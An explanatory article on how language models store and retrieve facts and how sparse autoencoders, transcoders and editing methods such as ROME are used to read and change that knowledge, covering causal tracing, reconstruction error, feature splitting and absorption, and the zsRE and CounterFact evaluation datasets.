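# Reading and editing a language model's factual knowledge with sparse autoencoders

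## How does a language model hold a fact, and what does a sparse autoencoder do to it?

Language models hold a lot of factual knowledge. Given the words "Paris is in the country of", a model will most likely continue with "France". It learned this fact during training and stores it somewhere in its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how such networks work internally, try to find where a fact is stored and how the model retrieves it. In knowledge editing, researchers try to change a fact, for instance because it is out of date, without retraining the model or disturbing anything else.

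A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that could help with both reading and editing a model's factual knowledge. It takes the vector of numbers that the model produces at some point in its computation and rewrites it as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. If one entry stood for "is in France" and another for "people there speak French", an experimenter could see which of the two the model was using, and change the first without changing the second. It is an open question whether real entries are nearly this tidy. Most of the evidence comes from models with public weights, such as GPT-2, Llama and Gemma, because the method requires access to the model's internal numbers.

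### The path of a fact through the model

Researchers usually write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Paris, is in the country, France). Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) use this form in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They test for a fact by giving the model a prompt that states the subject and relation, then measuring the probability it assigns to the object as the next token (a word or part of a word).

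Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The vector for one token at one layer is a hidden state, and each layer adds two things to it:

h (after the layer) = h (before the layer) + attention output + MLP output

Attention is the only part of the model that copies information from one token's position to another. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on each position separately. Each layer adds its output to the hidden state, which is therefore a running sum of the earlier layers' outputs, called the residual stream. In the GPT family, a token can draw only on the tokens before it, so the hidden state at "Paris" contains nothing about the question that follows. The model gathers the same information there whichever question about Paris comes next.

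Meng and colleagues used a method they named causal tracing to find which hidden states most affect a model's factual answers. They ran GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, on 1,000 factual prompts. They then added random noise to the subject's tokens, which lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. In a third run they kept the noise but restored a single hidden state to its clean value. Restoring the state at layer 15, on the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 points. Restoring only the MLP outputs at that token recovered at most 6.6 points, while restoring only the attention outputs recovered at most 1.6. So the middle MLP layers seem to contribute much of the information the model needs for the right answer as it processes the subject's name.

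In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) studied how the answer gets from there to the end of the prompt. For both GPT-2 XL and GPT-J (6 billion parameters), they took about 1,200 prompts that the model answered correctly and blocked attention from the last token to chosen earlier tokens, a few layers at a time. Blocking attention to the subject in the middle to upper layers cut the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words cut it by 35% to 45%, in earlier layers. Information about the relation therefore reaches the last token before information about the subject.

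They also checked what the subject's state contains by translating it into the vocabulary items it most favours. By the upper layers close to half of the top 50 items were words connected with the subject. Switching off ten consecutive early MLP layers in GPT-2 XL lowered that share by about 88%, whereas switching off attention lowered it by less than 30%. The answer itself was usually nowhere near the top of this list; its average rank was about 1,000. Attention then picked it out. For 68.2% of the prompts, at least one attention layer wrote an update to the last position whose top word was the final answer, while MLP layers did this for 31.3%. (Translating a middle layer's state into words is only an approximation, as the study concedes, and a rough one in early layers.)

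In "Paris is in the country of", the early and middle MLPs add many attributes of Paris to the state at "Paris". The words "is in the country of" add the requested relation to the last token's state, and upper attention layers use it to copy "France" from the state at "Paris" to the last token.

Later work keeps this outline but adds complications. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) sorts the attention heads (the parallel units of an attention layer) by what they attend to. Subject heads extract attributes of the subject, sometimes irrelevant ones. Relation heads respond to the relation and do not favour the correct answer over others. Mixed heads do both, and the answer comes from the sum of the heads' contributions. For facts that change over time, *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) reports two parallel routes in four open-weight models. One goes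 through the subject's last token, and the other carries the date directly to the final position. Most queries use both.

The location also varies with the model and the prompt. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) found that Qwen-based models rely more on early attention layers than GPT models do. It also tested 100 subjects that are a single token, as "Paris" often is, and found that the word right after the subject takes over part of the subject's role. A diffusion language model fills in masked words and can attend in both directions, yet *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found a similar handover from subject to answer position in one, at roughly layers 25 to 28.

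### What an MLP layer stores

An MLP has two weight matrices with a nonlinear function f between them. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, read the rows of the first as keys and those of the second as values. In their notation, without bias terms,

MLP(x) = f(x · k₁) v₁ + f(x · k₂) v₂ + …

Each term belongs to one neuron, a hidden unit of the MLP. The better the input x matches a neuron's key, the more of that neuron's value the layer adds to the residual stream. They tested this interpretation on a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text, with 4,096 neurons per layer. Graduate students looked at the 25 text fragments that most strongly activated each of 160 sampled keys and found at least one recurring pattern for every key.

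A fact such as "Paris is in France" seems to be a blend of many memories rather than an entry in a single neuron that one could edit. The students found 3.6 patterns per key on average, and a typical input activated between 10% and 50% of a layer's neurons. In at least 68% of cases, the word that the whole layer scored highest was not the top-scoring word of any single neuron in it.

### Why one neuron serves many concepts

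A neuron that responds to several unrelated things is polysemantic. The usual explanation is superposition, meaning that the network represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature is a direction in the space of hidden states that the model itself uses to represent a concept.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed how this can happen in very small networks. They trained a network to represent five features in two dimensions. When all the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and discarded the rest. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a feature that is fully on also registers along its neighbour's direction with a strength of cos 72°, or about 0.31, even when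 the neighbour is off. This overlap, called interference, adds error to the network's output unless the network filters it out, but the error stays small as long as few features are on at once.

A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at exact right angles, but the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with n. A model with more dimensions can therefore fit many more features with only slight overlap between them. This overlap complicates editing facts, because a push along one feature's direction also slightly changes what the model reads along neighbouring directions.

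Superposition in large models is still a hypothesis. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, point out that polysemantic neurons can arise even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own, and that dictionary methods can find interpretable directions where there is no superposition. Another reason not to look at single coordinates in the residual stream is that no operation in the model singles out the stream's axes, so a feature may lie along any direction.

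### The sparse autoencoder

An SAE tries to recover such directions from examples. For a hidden state h it computes

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

Here W_enc, W_dec, b_enc and b_dec are learned weights and σ is an activation function. The vector z is much longer than h, and nearly all of its entries are zero. For example, *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) expanded the 4,096 numbers of a Llama2-7B hidden state into 16,384. Each entry of z is the activation of one latent, and the matching column of W_dec is that latent's decoder direction. In the second equation, the reconstruction ĥ is the constant b_dec plus the sum of the active latents' decoder directions, each multiplied by its activation.

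To train the SAE, researchers run the language model over a large body of text, collect hidden states, and adjust the weights to make this quantity small:

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ S(z)

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second penalizes having many or large activations, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. The loss has no term for facts about Paris or anything else, so the experimenter has to find out after training which latents bear on a given fact.

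The common SAE variants differ in their activation function σ and their sparsity penalty. A ReLU SAE sets negative values to zero and penalises the sum of the remaining activations. A TopK SAE keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero, so it needs no sparsity penalty. A JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold for each latent, keeps values above it unchanged and sets the rest to zero. It penalises the number of active latents.

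These details matter for editing because the experimenter treats an activation as a measure of strength. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) explain in *Jumping Ahead* that the ReLU penalty shrinks activations below the size that would reconstruct h best. An SAE could also reduce that penalty by making its activations smaller and its decoder directions longer, so training usually fixes the directions at length one. Without a shared convention of this kind, an activation of 5 in two different SAEs would not represent the same amount of change in the model.

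The part of h that the SAE misses, e = h − ĥ, is the reconstruction error. Whether it looks small or large depends on how it is measured. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained a TopK SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4's residual stream, about five sixths of the way through the model. When they replaced the hidden states with the SAE's reconstructions, the model kept 98.2% of its predictive performance, relative to a baseline that sets the hidden states to zero. Zeroing the hidden states damages the model so badly that almost any reconstruction scores well by this measure. Gao and colleagues preferred to compare by training compute. With the SAE in place, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's training compute.

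A transcoder has the same two equations but takes an MLP's input and learns to predict that MLP's output. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, train it on

loss = ‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where x is the MLP's input, TC(x) is the transcoder's output and ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the activations. The result is a wider and sparser stand-in for the MLP, whose latents describe the step the layer performs. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *SCAN*, used public transcoders to trace 1,000 facts through Gemma2-2B and Qwen3-8B. About half of the latents that mattered sat at the last token of the prompt, and the last token of the subject brought the share above 75%. Those are the two positions that the blocking and restoring experiments had picked out without any dictionary.

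An MLP is already a kind of dictionary, with keys and values, and *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) argues that these keys and values are almost as easy to interpret as a sparse autoencoder's features.

### Ways to intervene

Reading z does not change the model, so to test whether a latent affects the model's output, an experimenter alters its activation, decodes the result into an altered hidden state, and runs the rest of the model from there. Setting the activation to zero is called ablation, setting it to another chosen value is clamping, and multiplying it by a constant is scaling. The experimenter can also copy in the latent's value from a different input, which is a form of interchange intervention.

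Huang and colleagues illustrate copying with two cities. The experimenter runs the model on "Paris is in the continent of" but replaces part of its hidden state with the value from "Tokyo is a large city". If the model now answers "Asia", that part carries the continent. If the model still completes "People in Paris speak" with "French" after the same replacement, that part does not carry the language. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) applies such tests to SAEs with prompts like "Paris is in the country of", using a trained mask to select which latents to copy from Tokyo to Paris.

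The choice of intervention affects what a result can show. Copying inserts a value that the model actually produced on some input, whereas most values one might clamp to never occur. For example, one SAEBench test, on removing knowledge about biology, clamps latents to negative numbers, which a ReLU latent never reaches on its own. Karvonen and colleagues observe that pushing a few latents hard can change the model's behaviour even when a concept is spread over many, while ablation, which sets latents to zero, removes the concept completely only if the experimenter has found all of them.

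All of these edits change activations, so the experimenter has to reapply them on each run, whereas an edit to the weights persists. The best-known weight-editing method, ROME, from Meng and colleagues, treats one MLP matrix W as a store of keys and values. It computes a key k that represents the subject and a value v that makes the model output the new object. Then it changes W so that Wk = v, while disturbing the other keys as little as possible. A successful edit does not prove that the fact was stored where the edit was made. Geva and colleagues, in their 2023 study of recall, cite a finding by Peter Hase and others that a fact can be changed by editing layers other than the ones where tracing locates it.

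If a is the vector of neuron activations inside the MLP, then changing the MLP's second matrix by ΔW adds ΔW·a to the residual stream. Liu and colleagues use this identity to treat both weight edits and activation edits as the addition of a vector. The effect of a weight edit depends on a, so it grows or fades with the input automatically, but an activation edit that should act only on questions about Paris needs a separate rule to detect those questions.

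### What happens to the error

Take a hidden state with two numbers, h = (3, 1), and an SAE with no constant term. Latent 1 has activation 2 and direction (1, 0). Latent 2 has activation 1.5 and direction (0.6, 0.8). The reconstruction is

ĥ = 2 × (1, 0) + 1.5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.9, 1.2)

and the error is e = (3, 1) − (2.9, 1.2) = (0.1, −0.2).

Now ablate latent 1. One way is to decode the edited latents and hand the model the result, which is (0.9, 1.2). This drops the error. The other way is to add the error back, which gives (1, 1). Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, write the error-preserving edit as

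h′ = h + W_dec (z′ − z)

where z′ holds the edited activations. The original state stays as it was, apart from the difference that the edit makes. The same arithmetic covers the other interventions on latent 1:

| Edit to latent 1 | New activation | Error kept | Error dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 2 | (3, 1) | (2.9, 1.2) |
| Ablate | 0 | (1, 1) | (0.9, 1.2) |
| Clamp to 5 | 5 | (6, 1) | (5.9, 1.2) |
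| Scale by one half | 1 | (2, 1) | (1.9, 1.2) |
| Copy from an input where it is 0.5 | 0.5 | (1.5, 1) | (1.4, 1.2) |

Latent 1 points along the first coordinate only, so editing it should leave the second coordinate at 1. Keeping the error does leave it at 1, but dropping the error moves it to 1.2 in every row, including the unedited one. If later layers use the second coordinate to work out which language people in Paris speak, the model's answer about language might change, and the experimenter would blame latent 1 for a change caused by the SAE's poor reconstruction. The poor reconstruction alone may also stop the model from answering "France", which would make a useless edit look successful. Running the model on the unedited reconstruction reveals the problem, but subtracting the effect of the reconstruction does not cleanly isolate the effect of the edit, because later layers are nonlinear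 and the two effects do not simply add up.

Reconstruction error also affects comparisons between methods. In the RAVEL experiments, the SAE's decoder output replaces the original state, so whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct is lost. Huang and colleagues warn that the larger this loss, the less faithful the SAE is to the model. The other methods they compare rotate the hidden state and rotate it back, which loses nothing beyond rounding error.

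Lamsiyah and colleagues caution that even when the error is kept, the edited state may be one that the model never produces naturally. Ablating a latent also doesn't remove everything along its direction. In the example, the first coordinate falls only from 3 to 1. Of the remaining 1, 0.9 comes from latent 2, whose direction overlaps with that of latent 1, and 0.1 comes from the error, which editing latents cannot change.

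## What can be read about a fact from the latents that fire?

With SAEs attached, an experimenter can run "Paris is the capital of" through a model and list every latent that fires, but the list is long. Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of SAEs for the Gemma-2 models, includes SAEs with about 16,000 latents for the residual stream after each of Gemma-2-2B's 26 layers, or 425,984 latents in all. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses versions in which about 100 latents fire per token at each layer. Some 10,700 to 31,100 latents changed activation between a prompt and an altered version of it. To read a fact from such a list, the experimenter has to choose which latents to examine and then work out what each one represents.

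### Subject, relation, topic or answer

A latent that fires on "Paris is the capital of" could mark something other than the full fact triple (Paris, is the capital of, France). It could mark the subject and fire on any mention of Paris, or mark the relation and fire whenever the text concerns what a place is the capital of. It could also mark a topic, such as anything French, or the answer, firing when "France" is likely to be the next word. Some latents seem to mark only whether the model recognises a name.

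All of these latents would fire on the original prompt, so it takes other prompts to tell them apart. In an idealised case, the latents would fire as follows:

| Prompt | Subject: Paris | Relation: capital of | Topic: French things | Answer: France | The triple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is the capital of | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Paris is a large | yes | no | yes | no | no |
| Tokyo is the capital of | no | yes | no | no | no |
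| Lyon is a city in | no | no | yes | yes | no |
| The capital of France is | no | yes | yes | no | yes |

A latent for the triple should fire on both prompts that ask for the fact, in either direction, and on none of the other prompts.

In the first prompt, such a latent could only fire after "Paris", because the hidden state at "Paris" is the same whichever question follows. A latent that fires at "Paris" may reflect that Paris is a capital, as one attribute among many, but not that the question is about this.

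Even several latents together don't necessarily identify the triple, because a list of active latents doesn't record which of them belong together. The sentence "Marseille, unlike Paris, has never been the capital of France" would probably activate latents for Paris, capitals and France, although it is a statement about Marseille. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) tests a simple form of this binding, the pairing of a word with its grammatical position, such as "actor" as the subject of a sentence. The score for each pair is the probability that a latent fires more strongly on a sentence containing the pair than on one without it. TopK SAEs scored lower than SAEs trained with the pairs as labels, which is unsurprising because an ordinary SAE's loss doesn't reward a latent for matching a particular pair.

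### Latents compared with neurons

In *The Knowledge Microscope*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025) asked whether latents are better units than MLP neurons for studying facts. They used Gemma-2 2B and 9B, with facts from ParaRel, a dataset that phrases each relation in several ways. Typical prompts are "The official language of Republic of Ingushetia is" (Russian) and "Heaton Park is located in" (Manchester).

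They measured a unit's influence by the relative drop in the probability of the right answer when they ablated it:

ΔProb = (p_before − p_after) / p_before

If the probability falls from 0.50 to 0.20, ΔProb is 0.6. Ablating the single most active latent in the residual stream after the MLP had roughly this effect, which was about three times the effect of ablating one neuron. Ablating every latent with an activation above 30% of the highest raised ΔProb to about 0.85, or 1.9 times the figure for neurons. Latents from the residual stream after the MLP had more effect than latents from the MLP's hidden units or from the stream just after attention.

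However, these numbers include damage from the SAE itself. According to the paper's appendix, the procedure discards the reconstruction error. The "before" probability comes from the unmodified model, and Chen and colleagues report no run with the unedited reconstruction. If the reconstruction alone had lowered the probability from 0.50 to 0.35, the ablation would account only for the fall from 0.35 to 0.20, a relative drop of 0.43. The neuron results include no such damage, because setting a neuron to zero leaves the rest of the layer unchanged. So the factor of three may overstate the advantage of latents, but we can't tell from the paper by how much.

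The way they selected units probably has the opposite effect. They picked neurons by using gradients to estimate how much each one affects the right answer, but ranked latents only by how strongly they fire.

That ranking has another problem, because a latent can fire strongly on almost any text. *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a separate study of Gemma-2-2B, found in preliminary experiments that ablating such latents made the output incoherent. Such a latent would therefore have a high ΔProb even if it had nothing to do with Ingushetia or Russian.

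It is also unclear which SAEs produced the results. The main text names Gemma Scope, whose SAEs use a JumpReLU activation, but the appendix gives settings for an SAE with a sigmoid activation and four latents per MLP neuron, trained for up to 100 epochs.

The second measure is an interpretability score. For each latent or neuron, Chen and colleagues ran 20 facts through the model and showed the three with the highest activations to gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, which wrote an interpretation. gpt-4o-mini then used that interpretation to predict the unit's activation on six new facts, three with high activations and three chosen at random, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. Latents averaged about 0.6, four times the neurons' score. The gap was smaller when the most active units were compared one at a time, with latents scoring about 0.7 and neurons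 under 0.4. A single fact can activate 20 or more neurons, and the weaker ones lower the neurons' average.

A test on six facts is coarse. Suppose a latent fires on every question about official languages, with activations of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9 on three such questions and zero on three questions about other topics. An interpreter that guesses "official languages" and predicts 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 gets a correlation above 0.99. The latent is interpretable, but it doesn't distinguish Ingushetia from any other place.

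A third experiment tested whether latents are monosemantic, that is, whether each responds to only one kind of thing. Chen and colleagues chose five relations, including official languages, employers and record labels, and identified the latents and neurons associated with them. They then gave the model sets of 2,591 facts, raising the share from the chosen relations from 0% to 100% in steps of 20 points. The latents' average activation rose steadily with the share. The neurons were already active at 0%, and their average hardly changed between 60% and 100%. In the 2B model, going from 60% to 80% raised the latents' activation by about three standard deviations and slightly lowered the neurons'.

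This is good evidence that the latents separate some relations from others. It says little about single facts, because the experiment varied the mix of relations and never compared one official language with another. Chen and colleagues did this on purpose. Each fact activates only a few latents, so two facts could look well separated by chance. A latent for the relation would pass the test, and so would one for a related topic. (They also turned their latents into a method for erasing private facts from the weights, called FeatureEdit.)

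### Countries and relations as separate parts

Deng and colleagues looked for groups of latents that fire together across layers. They ran Gemma-2-2B with Gemma Scope's 16,384-latent SAEs on the residual stream. The prompts asked for the capital, currency or main language of ten countries, and each began with three worked examples, such as "The capital city of Peru is Lima." At every layer they kept the five most active latents for each token. They linked two latents in neighbouring layers if their activations correlated above 0.9 across the tokens of the prompt. They then removed any latent that fires on more than 1% of tokens in a large body of text, and called each remaining connected group a component.

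Some components were specific to a country and others to a relation. The main China component was the same whether the prompt asked about the capital or the currency, and the language component was nearly the same for China and Nigeria. Eight of the ten country components began in the first layer, while the relation components were mostly in the last quarter to half of the network. Geva and colleagues found that information about the relation reaches the last token before information about the subject, so perhaps the late relation components do more to select the answer than to process the question.

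Ablating a component changed the model's most likely next tokens in a fairly systematic way:

| Question | Untouched | Country component ablated | Relation component ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of China | Beijing 97% | Madrid 39%, Warsaw 10% | "the" 12%, China 6.7%, Beijing 6.4% |
| Capital of Nigeria | Abuja 85% | New 7.7%, Islamabad 7.3% | Lagos 17%, "the" 12% |
| Currency of China | Yuan 80% | Euro 64%, Lira 20% | Yuan 59%, Ren 14% |
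| Language of China | Mandarin 59%, Chinese 37% | Spanish 49%, English 22% | Chinese 24%, China 18% |

Without the China component, the model still names a capital, but of another country. Without the capital component, its predictions mostly still relate to China but not to capitals. The currency row is an exception. "Yuan" remains the top prediction by a clear margin without the currency component, presumably because the three currency examples in the prompt also convey the relation.

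Deng and colleagues then tried to steer the model to specific wrong answers. They ablated the component that matched the question and amplified another, raising each of its latents by a fixed fraction of that latent's highest recorded activation. The prompts were new and had no worked examples. When they replaced the China component with the Nigeria component in a question about China's language, the model's top answer was "English", at 71%. When they instead replaced the language component with the capital component, the top answer was "Beijing", at 96%. They could also replace both components at once, so that the model answered a question about China's capital with Nigeria's language.

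| What they changed | Whole component, 2B | Single latent, 2B | Whole component, 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 96% | 83% | 93% |
| Relation | 93% | 83% | 97% |
| Both | 90% | 75% | 92% |

The middle column gives the results of using only the latent in each component whose ablation affected the output most. These single latents account for most of the effect, but the others contribute too.

Deng and colleagues replace the hidden state at each layer with the SAE's output, so these experiments also drop the reconstruction error. This omission matters less here than for ΔProb. A poor reconstruction can easily lower the probability of "Mandarin", but it would hardly raise "English" to the top whenever someone amplifies the Nigeria component. The 2B model also still answered the other country questions correctly with one country or relation component ablated, so the reconstruction had not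 ruined its recall.

The same Nigeria component leads to Abuja, the naira or English, depending on the relation it is combined with, so it can't be a record of any one of those facts. The latents seem to supply the subject and the relation, and the link from that pair to the answer probably lies in the weights of the layers that read them. Steering the subject and relation does not always produce the correct answer. When a prompt about China's language was steered to Nigeria's capital, Lagos (73%) ranked above the correct answer, Abuja (23%).

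The success rates are close to a best case, because Deng and colleagues chose the amplification strengths that scored highest on these prompts and hand-picked components whose ablation changed the answers in the expected way. For countries, success depended heavily on the strength, falling from 96% at 0.10 to 22% at 0.25. The method worked much less well on another task, transforming English verbs, where changing the relation succeeded only 23% of the time and never produced a correct synonym, antonym or past tense.

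Reading the descriptions of the latents was not enough to pick components. Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring SAEs, has machine-written descriptions of what each Gemma Scope latent responds to. None of the components from prompts about Spain had a latent whose description mentioned Spain, so a keyword search for "Spain" would have missed them. Some components for the word "beautiful" included latents described as being about Scotland, and some for translation languages included latents described as being about programming.

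The visible latents don't always include the ones the model needs. When Deng and colleagues tried their method on translation with transcoders for Gemma-2-2B, they found prompts on which they could ablate essentially all the most active latents and still get the same output. They think part of the relevant information was in the reconstruction error. Steering the target language worked only about 27% of the time. A rare fact may also have no latent of its own.

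### When one concept takes several latents

Even a simple concept such as "capital city" may not have a single latent. A small SAE might learn one latent for all capitals, while a larger SAE trained on the same hidden states might learn one for European capitals and another for Asian ones. This is called feature splitting. *C²R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) repeats the usual example, in which a latent for mathematics splits into latents for algebra, geometry and so on.

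In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) measured splitting on a spelling task because the right answer is known for every token. In a Gemma Scope SAE at layer 0 of Gemma-2-2B, they found one latent for tokens starting with a lower-case "l" and another for those starting with a capital "L". To detect splitting automatically, they trained a simple classifier on the single best latent, then on the best two, and so on. If adding a latent clearly improved the classifier, they counted the concept as split.

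They don't regard splitting as a serious problem in itself, since the pieces are still easy to recognise, but someone looking up a fact has to find all of them. An experimenter who found only the latent for European capitals would see it stay off for Tokyo, and might conclude that the model handles Tokyo in some other way. Ablating that latent would spoil the model's completion of "Paris is the capital of" but not of "Tokyo is the capital of", which could look like a precise edit to a fact about Paris.

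### When a specific latent replaces a general one

Absorption is harder to notice. It arises when one feature implies another, as being Paris implies being in France. Suppose the model represents "in France" by the direction (1, 0) and whatever is particular to Paris by (0, 1). Its state is then (1, 0) for a lesser-known French town and (1, 1) for Paris. An SAE could reconstruct these states in either of two ways:

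| | Separate latents | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of the "in France" latent | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Direction of the "Paris" latent | (0, 1) | (0.71, 0.71) |
| Activations for the town | France 1, Paris 0 | France 1, Paris 0 |
| Activations for Paris | France 1, Paris 1 | France 0, Paris 1.41 |

The SAE can reconstruct the states exactly with or without absorption. But absorption uses one active latent for Paris instead of two, and the activations add up to 1.41 instead of 2. It therefore gets a smaller penalty whether training penalizes the number of active latents or the sum of their activations. The SAE ends up with an "in France" latent that fires for French towns in general but not for Paris.

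Chanin and colleagues produced this effect in a toy model with four features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered each one perfectly. When one feature occurred only together with a more common one, the SAE learned the second pattern in the table.

They found the same thing in real SAEs, again with spelling, so the Paris example is only an illustration. At layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B, a latent that fires on most tokens beginning with "S" stays off for the token "short", and a latent for the word "short" fires instead. The "short" latent's direction is about a fifth as well aligned with "starts with S" as the general latent's, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of that direction. Ablating it had by far the largest effect on whether the model could name the first letter. After they removed the "starts with S" part from its direction, ablating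 the latent had no significant effect. They kept the reconstruction error in these experiments, so that error can't explain the result.

Absorption leads to a false negative for someone looking up a fact. They find a latent that fires on Lyon, Marseille and Nice, label it "in France", see that it is off for Paris, and conclude that the model isn't using the fact that Paris is in France. Reading the texts that activate the latent most strongly won't expose the mistake, because those texts show only where it fires. Edits would go wrong too. Ablating the "in France" latent would change the answers for the other cities but not for Paris, and ablating the "Paris" latent would remove the country along with everything else about the city.

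A latent for a well-known subject may combine many attributes. Chanin and colleagues recount that Bart Bussmann and others trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of a first one, and broke down a latent for Einstein into parts that included "German", "physicist" and "starts with E". The original latent would be too broad to use for changing only Einstein's nationality.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including some they trained for Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2 0.5B. Larger dictionaries and sparser activations made it more frequent. Their count is probably too low, because it includes only cases where the general latents are completely off and one other latent clearly dominates. They also compared the latents with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on labelled hidden states. No Gemma Scope SAE had first-letter latents that did as well as the probe.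 So an experimenter who already knows which concept to look for and has labelled examples may do better with a probe than with an SAE.

Some newer SAEs reduce both problems. Jin and colleagues point out that the usual penalties consider one hidden state at a time, and so have no reason to prefer that a concept use the same latent everywhere. Their method, C²R, adds a penalty that looks at a whole batch of hidden states. For each latent i it finds the latent j with the most similar decoder direction, and adds

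ρ² (‖Z_i‖₂ + ‖Z_j‖₂)

where ρ is the cosine similarity of the two directions (or zero if that is negative) and ‖Z_i‖₂ is the square root of the sum of latent i's squared activations over the batch. Suppose a concept appears in four hidden states with strength 1. If one latent covers all four, its term in the brackets is √4, or 2. If two latents cover two states each, the terms add up to √2 + √2, or about 2.83. The ordinary penalty on the sum of activations is 4 in both cases. The factor ρ² keeps the new penalty from merging unrelated concepts, whose directions are usually close to right angles.

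On layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 65,536 latents, C²R lowered splitting and absorption without making the reconstruction worse. Matryoshka SAEs, which train nested dictionaries of increasing size, lowered both further but reconstructed the hidden states less well. Jin and colleagues also ran the RAVEL test, which checks whether latents can change one attribute of a subject without changing others, and found that SAEs with C²R did only about as well as those without it.

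## How is an edit to a model's knowledge judged?

Suppose an experimenter edits a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, a stock example that *Circuit-Diff* (2026) still uses to study transcoder latents. The edited model now completes "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Rome", but it might say "Rome" only after those exact words, or after any question about a landmark. Researchers in knowledge editing therefore measure reliability, generalisation and locality. Reliability is the share of edits for which the model gives the new answer to the prompt used to make the edit. Generalisation is the share of rewordings of that prompt that also get the new answer. Locality is the share of unrelated prompts whose answers stay the same.

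| Prompt | Before | Wanted after | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Eiffel Tower is in the city of | Paris | Rome | Reliability |
| To visit the Eiffel Tower, book a flight to | Paris | Rome | Generalisation |
| The Louvre is in the city of | Paris | Paris | Locality |
| The Eiffel Tower was completed in | 1889 | 1889 | Locality |

Reliability, generalisation and locality each mean little without the others. A model that answers "Rome" to everything has perfect reliability and generalisation but almost no locality, and an unedited model has perfect locality.

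It isn't always obvious which facts are unrelated to an edit. *Long-form evaluation of model editing* (2024) has raters judge whole passages written by the edited model, including whether a passage on a related subject still agrees with the old facts. Its example of a top rating, for an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome, is a passage that places both the Champ de Mars and the nearby tower in Paris. The passage is still correct about the Champ de Mars, but it shows that the edit failed. One could also argue that the edit should have moved the Champ de Mars to Rome, since it is the park in front of the tower.

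### zsRE and CounterFact

Two older datasets supply most of the prompts for these measures. *Zero-Shot Relation Extraction via Reading Comprehension* (Levy, Seo and colleagues, 2017) introduced zsRE to train systems that extract facts from text. Crowd workers saw sentences with the subject masked and wrote questions that fitted all of them, such as "In which country is X?". This gave 1,192 question templates for 120 relations. Editing researchers later adapted the dataset so that each record has a fact to edit, a rewording, and an unrelated question drawn at random to test locality.

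Randomly chosen questions are a poor test of whether an edit has damaged a model's other knowledge. Meng and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL with seven versions of existing and new methods, using 10,000 zsRE records. The unedited model answered 24.2% of the unrelated questions correctly, and the edited models answered between 23.2% and 24.9% correctly. Damage tends to show up on subjects close to the edited one, which random questions rarely cover.

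CounterFact tests for damage to other facts where it is likely. Each of its 21,919 records has a false fact to write in, two rewordings and ten "neighbourhood" prompts about subjects that share the original answer. For the Eiffel Tower, these would be other places in Paris, such as the Louvre or the Champs-Élysées. Plain fine-tuning of GPT-2 XL lowered the locality score on these prompts from 78.1% to 40.4%, compared with a drop of only one point on zsRE. A version of fine-tuning that limits how much the weights can change scored 70.3% on neighbours but only 48.7% on rewordings. ROME scored 75.4% on neighbours and 96.4% on rewordings.

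For all three measures, CounterFact compares two probabilities instead of looking at what the model would actually write. (It scores longer passages written by the model separately, for fluency and for similarity to texts about subjects that share the new answer.) An edit succeeds if

P(new answer) > P(old answer)

and a neighbour is unharmed if the inequality runs the other way. "Rome" at 3% and "Paris" at 2% would count as a successful edit, even if the model's most likely continuation were something else. Likewise, the probability of "Paris" for the Louvre could fall from 0.90 to 0.50 while "Rome" rose from 0.01 to 0.40, and the Louvre would still pass. The unedited model's 78.1% also means that in about a fifth of cases GPT-2 XL preferred the false answer for a neighbour before anyone had touched it.

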